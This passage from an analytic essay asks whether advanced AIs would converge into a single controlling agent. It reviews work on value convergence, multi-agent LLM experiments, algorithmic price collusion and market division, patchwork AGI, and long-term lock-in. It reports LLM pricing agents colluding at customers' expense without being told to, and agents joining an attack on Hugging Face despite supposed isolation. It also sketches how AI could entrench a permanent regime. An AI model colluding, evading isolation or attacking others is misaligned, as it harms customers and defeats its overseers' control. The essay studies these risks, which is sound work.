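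A singleton would not need the shared values to be correct, because minds that all made the same moral mistake would be just as united as minds that all got it right. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft manuscript, that almost every failure to align an AI might produce the same wrong goals. That would unite the AIs only if they could achieve those goals together. If every failed AI wanted above all to keep itself in control, their goals would conflict, as those of Francis and Charles did.

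The agreement would also have to be nearly universal. If 99% of powerful minds converged on the same values and the rest wanted to overthrow them, the majority would need some way to stop the minority. The majority might succeed, but order would then depend on superior force as well as shared values.

### Is there one best way to cooperate?

Advanced minds might agree even without moral facts if there were a single best way for them to work together. In March 2026, Sandberg and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach discussed whether superintelligences will converge into a "cosmic singleton", in a conversation listed on the Lifeboat Foundation's site as *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg — AI, Consciousness and the Cyborg Leviathan*.

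Bach told the podcaster Jim Rutt in *EP 334 Worldviews* that he thinks people form agents larger than themselves, such as families, companies and civilisations. A family member can ask what the family needs from them, as well as what they want from it. Two groups that meet can find a reason to respect each other's purposes, beyond keeping the peace, by forming a larger agent that serves both. Bach thinks this process can continue up to "the global optimum of collectively enacted agency", which is what he means by God.

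This leads to a singleton only if there is just one such optimum, advanced minds would find it, and they would put it before their own projects. Bach offers some support for the last assumption in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, where he asks what the longest game is that someone could play. Cancer plays a shorter game than the body it grows in, because its cells multiply for a while and then usually die with their host. A mind that planned far enough ahead might avoid that mistake. But a tumour that could survive without the body would lose nothing by killing it, and a superintelligence might be able to survive without everyone else.

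There is also probably more than one optimum. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. The choice is harder when interests conflict, because two AIs dividing resources can each prefer a different split, even if neither split wastes anything.

Bach faced a similar objection in the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021). He suggested there is probably an optimal number of trees on Earth, even if nobody knows what it is and it changes over time. The physicist Anthony Aguirre answered that different beings would prefer different numbers and have no agreed way to combine their preferences. Bach replied that preferences ultimately serve complexity, meaning roughly how much life the planet can support. Aguirre said people do not have to follow evolution. Bach agreed, but warned that ignoring it would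 probably limit how long they could last.

This gives Bach a standard for calling one arrangement better than another, but it doesn't give a mind a reason to adopt that standard if it cares about something else or would rather be in charge of a smaller living world.

In the same conversation, Bach gave a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would want to share agency. People benefit from other people because they die young, have small brains and cannot be everywhere at once. He could see no obvious reason for a mind without these limits to want competitors, and thought it would ideally subdue everything. He also said that people stop feeling united when they discover that their interests differ. If so, cooperation might weaken as minds become more capable, and a single agent would be more likely to form through conquest.

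Sandberg's idea of law as a "natural intelligence singleton" requires much less agreement, since people can obey the same laws even if they have nothing else in common.

### Does competition produce cooperative values?

Millidge thinks competing AIs might develop values similar to human ones, for the same reasons humans did, though many people worry that competition would destroy every value that did not help AIs gain resources or copy themselves. Millidge argues that human values came from this kind of competition. People who help each other can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy helps prevent anyone from becoming too powerful. Societies later developed these feelings into ideas such as duty and justice.

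His argument assumes that AIs will compete under conditions like those that shaped humans, and that similar conditions will produce similar values. Among other things, the competitors must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from trade, and remember how others have treated them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why some of these conditions matter. With the scores used earlier, two cooperating players get 3 each per round, two defecting players get 1 each, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. Suppose the victim of a betrayal never cooperates again. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, a player can expect 6 points in total whether it cooperates throughout or betrays the other at the start. If the chance is higher, cooperation gives a higher expected total. But a player strong enough to keep scoring 3 per round after cooperation breaks down can expect more points from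 betrayal, unless another round is always certain.

People living alongside superintelligences might be the weak player in this example. AIs could be kind and fair to each other because they could hurt each other, yet have no such reason to be kind to people. One commenter on Millidge's talk pointed to how humans have treated other species. Another said that it is useful for corporations to have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world with only corporations would be dead. Someone who appears to be Millidge agreed in a reply that cooperation may be common among AIs without including humans or leading to values that people would call good.

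AIs might also cooperate without valuing cooperation. Millidge regards rules such as "do not steal" as shortcuts that save people from working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. A mind with enough computing power might do the calculation every time, and would then cooperate only while the result favoured cooperation. A commenter argued that a mind doesn't have to be superintelligent to drop a habit that is merely useful. Children learn to ask their parents for lifts, and stop when they can drive. Caring about a friend for the friend's own sake is much more durable, but competition between AIs may not produce it.

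Millidge's argument supports agreement on rules better than agreement on goals. Anger at cheats is useful only where somebody might gain by cheating, so agents that need it still have conflicting interests. The selection he describes also depends on a multipolar world, with many agents of similar power. If those agents later merged into a singleton, it might inherit their cooperative values, but competition would no longer maintain those values.

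### Would the values of an advanced mind be simple enough to share?

In the arguments so far, a mind's values are something it could write down and compare with another's. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that evolved values are too numerous for that. Animals have many internal stand-ins for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them. These mechanisms evolved at different times for different problems, and nothing combines them into a single score. For example, a hungry dieter eats freely and remembers the diet once full. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful, because a concern that was overridden a moment ago can take over when circumstances change, as fear does when a twig snaps.

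Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess, so any intelligent system has to ignore nearly all of them. He thinks it uses its values to pick out the relevant ones. Language models learned human values and human knowledge from the same texts, so he expects that a model planning a paperclip factory would never consider using people as raw material.

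This is a good reason to doubt that a system trained mainly on human writing would have a bizarre goal, but it is much weaker as a claim about intelligence in general. Chess programs cannot examine 10⁸⁸ games either, yet they learned to recognise promising moves with no goal except winning, and they beat every human player. Chess is far simpler than the world, but it shows that a mind can ignore irrelevant possibilities without having humane values.

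Heylighen is mainly describing variety *within* a mind, so two minds could in principle share the same mixture of values. They might still make different decisions, because which value takes priority depends on the situation. An AI on a crowded planet and another on an empty one could have the same values but rank safety and growth differently. To act as a single agent, they would need a way to settle such differences, which shared values alone would not provide.

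He says language models also take their goals from their users, so two models with the same ethics could still oppose each other, like honest lawyers on opposite sides of a case.

### Could distant civilisations share norms?

In his 2024 draft, Bostrom thinks humanity probably shares existence with a "cosmic host", meaning the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. The host might consist of civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe, the operators of a simulation that contains us, gods, or superintelligences that humans have yet to build. Its members might follow shared cosmic norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. If they do, Bostrom argues, people have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms.

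He describes two ways the host could become united. Its members' preferences might converge, perhaps because societies that have AI advisers and can redesign themselves tend to develop the same values. He doesn't think the disagreements between human societies so far are strong evidence against this, because technology will change the conditions so much. Alternatively, members with different preferences might coordinate, either by dealing with each other directly or by predicting each other's choices and adjusting their own. For example, two countries at war might each want to win, but both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

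The norms Bostrom imagines are mostly rules for living together. A "good cosmic citizen" would cooperate widely and respect the host's preferences, but might be free to use some of its resources for its own purposes. The rules could also take many forms. For example, each civilisation might have one vote, or its votes might depend on how much energy it controls or how long it has existed. Advanced minds could all agree that there should be cosmic norms but disagree about which of these systems to use.

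*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a LessWrong essay, identifies five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument, each dependent on the ones before it. Ideas of rationality must apply to superintelligences and aliens, at least some of their civilisations must be able to coordinate on a large scale, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

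Even if cosmic norms exist, they would not make the whole cosmos a singleton, because many civilisations would be out of each other's reach. The norms could still affect a singleton on Earth. If it believed that distant civilisations expected restraint and would in return give better treatment to things it cared about, it might leave some resources for others even though nobody nearby could force it to.

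## Do groups of AI systems already behave like one agent?

Researchers cannot yet observe superintelligences merging, bargaining or converging, but they can study how today's AI systems behave in groups. Most of their experiments use AI agents, which are language models that work on a task in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. A group of agents could resemble a single agent in several ways. The group might solve problems that its members cannot solve alone, or its members might take on roles that only make sense as parts of a whole, or start to serve a common interest without being told to.

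### Do groups outperform single systems?

Several AI agents can work on different parts of a problem at once, but they have to divide the work and tell each other what they find. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when this is worth the trouble. Their team, mostly at Google, gave six kinds of task to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group:

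- in *independent* groups, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers without checking them;
- in *centralised* groups, a coordinator assigned the work and reviewed the results;
- in *decentralised* groups, the agents debated until they agreed;
- in *hybrid* groups, a coordinator was in charge but the agents could also talk to each other.

The groups had up to four agents. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent more steps than each member of a group. The last two columns of the table show how much higher or lower the groups' success rates were, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

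| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results differed greatly between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news. In the planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

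Groups also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimated that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is only a rough rule, because the best groups slightly improved on a single agent at office tasks, where it already succeeded 63% of the time, and the full statistical model explained just 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. If the rule holds, better models will make groups unnecessary for many of today's tasks. But people will probably also give better models harder tasks, at which a single agent will often fail.

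A coordinator seemed to limit the damage from mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew 17-fold as they spread through the work of independent groups, but only 4.4-fold in groups with a coordinator. The effect on final results was much smaller, with groups typically failing only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. This is mild evidence that a large group of AI systems would work better with a coordinator.

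Making a group larger does not reliably make it better. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups in which every member runs the same model. With small models, performance only got worse as groups grew. With larger models, adding members could improve performance at first, but on reasoning tasks accuracy fell sharply once a group passed its best size.

One agent may also be able to replace a group. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that a single agent with a library of skills can perform about as well as a group while processing much less text. The agent starts to pick the wrong skill when the library contains too many similar ones, though sorting them into a hierarchy helps. Whether an office uses one agent or twelve may therefore be a technical detail, and the number of agents is a poor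 measure of whether the world is becoming more plural.

These experiments are a hard test for groups because they give each group roughly the same computing power as a single agent. A rich company could run thousands of agents at once and finish in a day what would take one agent years. Results from groups of four are weak evidence about whether thousands of agents would stay coordinated.

### Is a group more than its members?

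A group can do better than its members just because several attempts are better than one. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for something more integrated in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

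Agents that think alike can get stuck in this game. Suppose the target is 64. If all ten say 6, the total is 60, and if they all say 7, it is 70, so they may go back and forth forever. They could win if four settled on 7 and the other six on 6.

Riedl looked for such complementary behaviour by measuring *synergy*, which is information that several things provide together but none provides alone. Suppose you toss two coins, and a lamp lights up only if they land differently. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, but seeing both tells you for certain. The opposite is *redundancy*, where several things provide the same information, as two accurate clocks do.

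For any two agents, the information that their present guesses give about their next guesses has four parts:

I = U₁ + U₂ + R + S.

U₁ is what only the first agent's guess reveals, U₂ is what only the second's reveals, R is what either would reveal, and S is the synergy. In the lamp example, I is one bit and all of it is synergy. If two agents show more synergy than randomly shuffled data would, their behaviour contains a pattern that nobody could find by studying them one at a time. Riedl also tested whether the group's total error revealed more about its next total error than the sum of what each agent's guess revealed separately.

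Riedl ran 600 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups got plain instructions. In another third, each agent also got a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The rest got personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He found synergy in all three versions, but only the last instruction made the agents' guesses a reliable guide to where the group was heading. Agents in those groups also developed the most distinct roles.

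The evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the effect appears clearly only when Riedl analyses many games together. In the test based on the group's total error, only about 3.5% of individual games gave a significant result at the 5% level, no more than chance would normally produce. An observer watching one group would probably not notice the effect.

The groups whose agents reasoned about each other did not win significantly more often, either. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Riedl concludes that a group needs both a shared aim and different roles, as human groups do. In earlier trials, each additional member reduced the odds of winning by about 8%. Riedl also tried four other models, of which a small version of Llama mostly failed and Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the other agents would do.

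*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests like Riedl's before they call a group of agents more than the sum of its parts. That would be better than inferring it from a high score. Riedl does not claim that his groups outperformed a single agent, which could find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

Synergy is also a much weaker property than group agency in List and Pettit's sense. A system of two coins and a lamp has synergy but no goals. Riedl gave his agents their goal, and they had no procedure for settling disagreements.

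### Collusion without instructions

Agents might also cooperate when their instructions make them rivals. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round, the agents chose their prices, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise their firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. They could communicate only through the prices they set.

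In this market, each unit costs 1 to make. Two firms that cared only about the current round would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Each firm would earn about 34 per round if both charged 1.92, compared with 22 if both charged 1.47. But a firm that cut its price to 1.65 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41 in that round. Both firms therefore gain when both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other.

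In 42 runs with GPT-4, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. With instructions that emphasised profit, their total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were considerably lower, though still above the competitive level, when a different set of instructions reminded the agents that lower prices usually sell more.

The agents' written plans for the next round gave the researchers a clue to their behaviour. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because those 239 were a tiny part of the more than 88,000 sentences the agents wrote, the researchers also ran a direct test. When they returned to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the game continue, the agent charged substantially more. The agents also tended to respond to a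 price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, which is how human cartels discourage cheating.

The problem seems to persist with more capable models. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, and with different kinds of pricing agent competing against each other.

Firms can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two agents two products to sell over 50 rounds. The first agent could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the second had the opposite costs. Each agent decided how much of each product to make, and each product's price was 100 minus half the number of units of that product on sale.

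Under ordinary competition, both firms would sell both products, with the cheaper producer of each supplying about 64% of it, and each firm would earn about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead had one product to itself, it could earn 1,800. A firm that then re-entered its rival's market would gain up to 200 at first, but the rival could do the same to it.

In one run with GPT-4.1, each agent stopped selling the product that cost it more to make, never returned to it, and became the only seller of the other product. The benefit to customers fell to about 73% of its competitive level, not far above the 67% that two perfect monopolies would produce. Some of this specialisation was efficient because it lowered production costs, but the agents also colluded in a run where the costs were 49 and 50, so efficiency cannot be the main explanation. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested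 divided the markets, although only a few also restricted output at customers' expense.

Two such firms look like one to a customer, but each agent was trying to maximise its own firm's profit, as instructed, and had no reason to care about the other's. Their cooperation depended on the threat of retaliation in later rounds, and changing a sentence in their instructions was enough to weaken that cooperation. A cartel like this is much less united than a merged firm, whose divisions share an owner and would gain nothing by undercutting each other.

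Agents have also coordinated on a large scale outside such games. An independent investigation published by METR in August 2026 found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other.

### Advanced AI as a society

Some researchers expect advanced AI to arrive as a society of agents. The engineer Eric Drexler made an early version of this argument in 2019 with a model called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected superhuman abilities to come from many systems that each did a limited task, such as designing a circuit or checking a proof. Together they could even automate AI research, without any single system having long-term goals of its own. Since then, individual language models have become far more versatile than such services, although people still usually give them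 limited tasks.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are each less capable than an AGI. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might find the company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns the work and writes up the results. Standard protocols already let agents use each other's tools and pass on tasks. A better way to assign work could suddenly make the group much more capable, and people might not notice immediately. The paper therefore recommends watching for networks that regularly solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone.

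Their case is mainly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will often choose a cheaper specialist model. If the best models also become cheap, specialist models may still cost slightly less.

Kim and colleagues' results partly support this idea. Groups were much better than single agents at financial analysis, the example Tomašev and colleagues use. But the advantage tended to disappear where a single agent was already competent, so a patchwork might last only until individual systems catch up. Cheap specialists could prolong it, but only if coordinating them cost less than they saved.

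*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the idea of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents in changing combinations, and they compare the result to a growing city.

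Evans and colleagues also cite their research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through hard problems in a kind of debate between different points of view. These debates appeared even though developers had rewarded the models only for correct answers. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning is social even inside one mind.

This finding may point the other way, because a model that debates with itself still gives one answer and has one developer. A single agent can therefore contain something like a society. The historical argument is stronger, but it does not rule out a single agent either. Bureaucracy helped create states, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a state can act with an agency that none of its members fully controls.

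Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse teams of AI agents are more likely than one superintelligent agent to make scientific breakthroughs. A diverse team searches more widely, takes longer to settle on a wrong answer, and can leave careful checking to some members and bold guesses to others. Their example of a field settling too early is research on stomach ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right.

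Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. It shows that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. But everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees about which solutions are better. The theorem therefore supports using a variety of methods, which a single ruler could also do, but gives no reason to expect a variety of goals.

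### Would competition make such a society cooperative?

Millidge argued that competition between AIs could favour cooperative values. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, accept that selection can produce cooperation, but only under conditions that AI systems often fail to meet. Agents must deal with the same partners repeatedly and recognise them. They also need reputations and ways to punish cheats, and selection has to work before the damage becomes too great. But AI agents often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and a company whose agent gets a bad reputation can retrain it or hide its role behind a shell company.

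Trivedi and colleagues use "solipsistic" to mean that developers train a system as if the world will not react to it. They imagine three AI services that compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco by making bookings that nobody intends to use. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people have nowhere to eat, even though every system has done what its developer wanted.

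A more intelligent service might try to predict how the restaurants will respond. But the restaurants could respond to its predictions too, and past data would not show what happens when such a service is widely used. Trivedi and colleagues think this limits what greater intelligence can do to solve the problem.

The pricing experiments met most of the conditions for cooperation. The same two agents played many rounds, saw the results of each other's choices and could retaliate. They cooperated, but at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues count this as a failure, because they define cooperation as the process by which a whole society finds arrangements that are good for it. Selection could therefore turn out badly for people if agents don't cooperate at all, or if they cooperate only with each other.

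Neither outcome is inevitable. Governments could require agents to have permanent identities and public records, which would make reputations harder to escape. But they would need other measures against cartels, because agents that can recognise their rivals can also collude with them more easily. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to design such institutions together with the agents, and to test agents against others that adapt to them.

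### Copies, owners and rulers

Most of the agents in these experiments had a lot in common. Riedl built each group from a single model, and Lin and colleagues always paired identical models. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, both agents ran on GPT-4 and had the same instructions. Two copies of a model with similar information may choose similar prices just because they reason alike. Using different models only partly solves this problem, because most language models learn from much of the same human writing, which includes plenty of advice about avoiding price wars. If rival developers trained superintelligences in very different ways, those systems might find it harder to predict each other.

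But similarity does not always help. In Riedl's game, thinking alike was the main obstacle, and agents were better at finding distinct roles when he gave them different personas. A society of copies might therefore keep to a common policy very well but need a deliberate way to divide the work.

The stakes were also much lower than they would be between superintelligences. A pricing agent that trusts its rival too much loses some profit and can retaliate in the next round, but a superintelligence that disarms too early may never be able to retaliate. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence about whether such rivals could trust each other.

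The experiments are more informative about a situation that could arise much sooner, in which competing firms run copies of one model. Such copies can act together against outsiders while each still obeys its own firm. That would be a serious problem for customers and regulators, but far short of a singleton.

A society of agents can also have a single ruler. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes groups of agents by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company with a million agents could let them specialise, argue and trade, and the result might look like the growing city that Evans and colleagues describe. But the company could still replace any agent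 or stop them all. If nobody else could resist the company, its agents would be part of a singleton.

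## Could a single order last for millions of years and hold across space?

An organisation that gained control of every powerful AI system could later lose it. In Taagepera's data, large states typically stayed near their peak for 130 years, which implies a risk of decline of about 0.5% a year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a singleton would have to cut that risk to less than one in a million a year.

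A singleton that managed this might produce *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as its values or rulers, stays fixed for a very long time. *What is lock in*, an essay that compares definitions, includes a strict one by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AI singleton has locked in its values if they never change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, use a looser definition, under which lock-in happens when a wide range of possible long-run outcomes shrinks to a much narrower one. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might keep changing for centuries, but some previously possible futures would no longer be likely.

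### Why regimes have ended

Rulers die. When Alexander the Great died at 32, his generals fought over his empire and divided it. Values also drift. By the late 1980s, many Soviet officials no longer believed in the system they ran. Regimes fall to revolts, as in Petrograd in 1917, when soldiers joined the crowds they had orders to shoot. They also fall to outsiders, such as the Mongols who took Baghdad in 1258 and ended the caliphate there. Disasters can weaken them too. In the 1520s an epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor, and his sons were still fighting over the succession when the Spanish arrived.

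Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove these causes. They conclude that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

This is a claim about what people could do, and it holds only if developers know how to give AI systems the goals they intend and the institution has enough economic and military power behind it to defend itself against everyone else. The order would also end if something outside the institution's control defeated it, or if the institution's own values required a change.

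### Remembering a goal exactly

Scribes who copy a book by hand add mistakes, and later scribes copy those mistakes. A computer can instead compare several copies of a file and restore whatever most of them contain. If a file has a billion bits (ones and zeros), and each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping every year, then with 25 copies and a repair every year, the chance of even one wrong bit in the repaired file over a billion years is only about 5%. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a fault in the repair program could corrupt all of them at once.

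If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, protecting them would be this simple. Today's language models have no such file, but their owners could still store the whole network, which is what William MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Drawing on Finnveden and colleagues, he describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
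2. It lets this system run the country, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the system.
3. It stores copies of the system in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have their first goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

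### Removing the other causes

A digital ruler would not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also stop human rulers from ageing.

Values would have fewer chances to drift if each generation could design the next. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems whose goals their makers choose. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs, and a zealot could then make his faith immune to evidence. Some edits would be self-protecting, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire.

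Loyal machines could put down revolts that human soldiers might join. A regime that could design its citizens might not need to watch them, because it could design them never to want to rebel.

Bostrom also thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He sees cryptography as an obstacle to central control, since encryption would let rebels communicate secretly. But encryption protects messages only in transit, so a government that controlled people's devices could read what they typed before the devices encrypted it. The same government could use encryption to stop rebels from sending false orders to its machines. Cryptography therefore hinders central control mainly where people can still own computers that the authorities have not built or tampered with.

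A singleton has no outside rivals, at least within its reach. New inventions might also stop being a threat once it reached what MacAskill calls technological maturity, the point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could. Before then, it would have to survive each new weapon and idea. Better forecasting would help it withstand floods and epidemics, and keeping copies of its AI systems in many places would let them survive most local disasters.

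A new regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 such periods, the government would have ruled for 1.3 million years. If it had a 5% chance of losing power in each period, its chance of lasting that long would be about 42%. If it halved the risk with each new period, the chance would be about 90%. Even the first case is demanding, because each period is twice as long as the last, so keeping the risk per period constant means roughly halving the risk per year each time.

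Rulers would probably try to make their order last. MacAskill points to the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. He also notes that people with good values have a motive to entrench them, since otherwise a fascist regime might one day take over. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the long-run future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

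### Would a stored goal keep its meaning?

A constitution can survive word for word and still not settle a new case. For example, one written before anyone could copy a mind might forbid killing citizens. If citizens centuries later make copies of themselves to do an afternoon's work and delete them in the evening, somebody has to decide whether that is killing. The original AI system could rule on it, but somebody would first have to explain to the system what copying is and how people feel about it, and a slanted explanation could bias the ruling.

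The regime could reload several originals and let opposing sides brief them, but the originals might then disagree. If different parts of the army followed different rulings, a dispute over interpretation could lead to civil war. A rule for breaking ties would prevent this, but it might select a ruling the founders would have hated.

This objection weakens the claim that the founders' *values* would last more than the claim that some fixed order would. A judge can still enforce decisions that would have astonished the founders. A ruler could also choose values that include a procedure for changing them, in which case the procedure lasts even though the values may change. Such an order might look very different after a million years without ever having broken its own rules.

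### Growth from within

A constitution fixes only what its writers thought to mention. Suppose it fixes the laws and the command of the army but lets government departments compete for computing power. A department that puts a little more effort into expanding will expand faster, whatever its original job was. If it started at one millionth the combined size of the others and grew 1% a year faster, it would match them in about 1,400 years, which is long for a human government but very short compared with a million years.

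The department could turn against the whole without planning to, as a cancer cell does. Copying errors and small differences in training would create variation among the parts, and those best at gaining resources would become more common. The same could happen inside a single mind if habits of thought that got more of its attention grew stronger as a result.

Inspectors could compare every department with its original design and cut back any that had grown. This would work for growth they knew how to measure. But the inspectors would also need resources, so the regime would have to keep the inspectorate from growing too. It could write tighter rules that left less to compete over, but an order with a rule for everything would be less able to respond to a disaster its rules weren't written for.

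### Errors without rivals

Competition corrects states that make mistakes. Bostrom observes that if a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better ideas may filter in from abroad. Its people can also see from more successful societies that they could live differently. A singleton that went wrong would have none of these outside corrections.

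A singleton could last indefinitely if its mistakes made its subjects miserable without weakening its police, but if it neglected its defences against asteroids, it might not discover the error until too late. Millidge adds that a lack of competitive pressure, which he calls slack, mostly produces random drift, and that most random changes make an organism less fit. Error correction could stop drift in stored goals, but it would be much harder to apply to everything that makes a civilisation competent, such as the skill of its engineers or the honesty of its reports.

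Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it, so that some could learn from the failures of others. But regions independent enough to really test the singleton's policies might also be independent enough to break away. If it controlled them more tightly, it would be worse at correcting its mistakes, so either choice would carry some risk for a singleton that wanted to last forever.

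### How far can one authority reach?

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) sums up a common picture in which a stable singleton sends perfect copies of itself across the galaxy at close to the speed of light, and its values become law wherever the copies arrive. But nothing can travel faster than light, so the singleton's orders could not arrive much sooner than the copies themselves.

The table shows how long a signal takes to cross four distances. The last column shows how long the wait would feel to a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person.

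| Distance | One-way delay | Delay for a mind 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's diameter | 0.04 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Across a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | Nearly 4 months |
| To the nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | 42,000 years |
| Across the galaxy | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

One authority could easily supervise the Earth. For fast minds, governing a swarm of machines around the Sun would be more like governing an empire by sailing ship, because messages would take so long relative to the speed of their thoughts. Central government as people know it would be impossible between stars. If a colony at the nearest star rebelled, the news would take 4.2 years to reach the Earth, and a fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive 4.3 years after that. A colony on the far side of the galaxy would have 200,000 years to prepare.

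An authority on Earth would not know whether it had rivals elsewhere in the galaxy. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) estimates that if two civilisations existed in our galaxy at the same time, they would have to last more than about 100,000 years to have a chance of discovering each other.

A colony therefore has to decide for itself, and the order can stay united only if whoever arrives already has the right goals. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested that people might want to work out what should be true for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet, because later they will be too dispersed to coordinate.

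### How fast could an order spread?

There might be little time for this once expansion began. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every reachable galaxy. They used only methods that known physics allows, though nobody can yet build the machines. They assumed that suitable AI and self-copying machines would arrive within the next few millennia.

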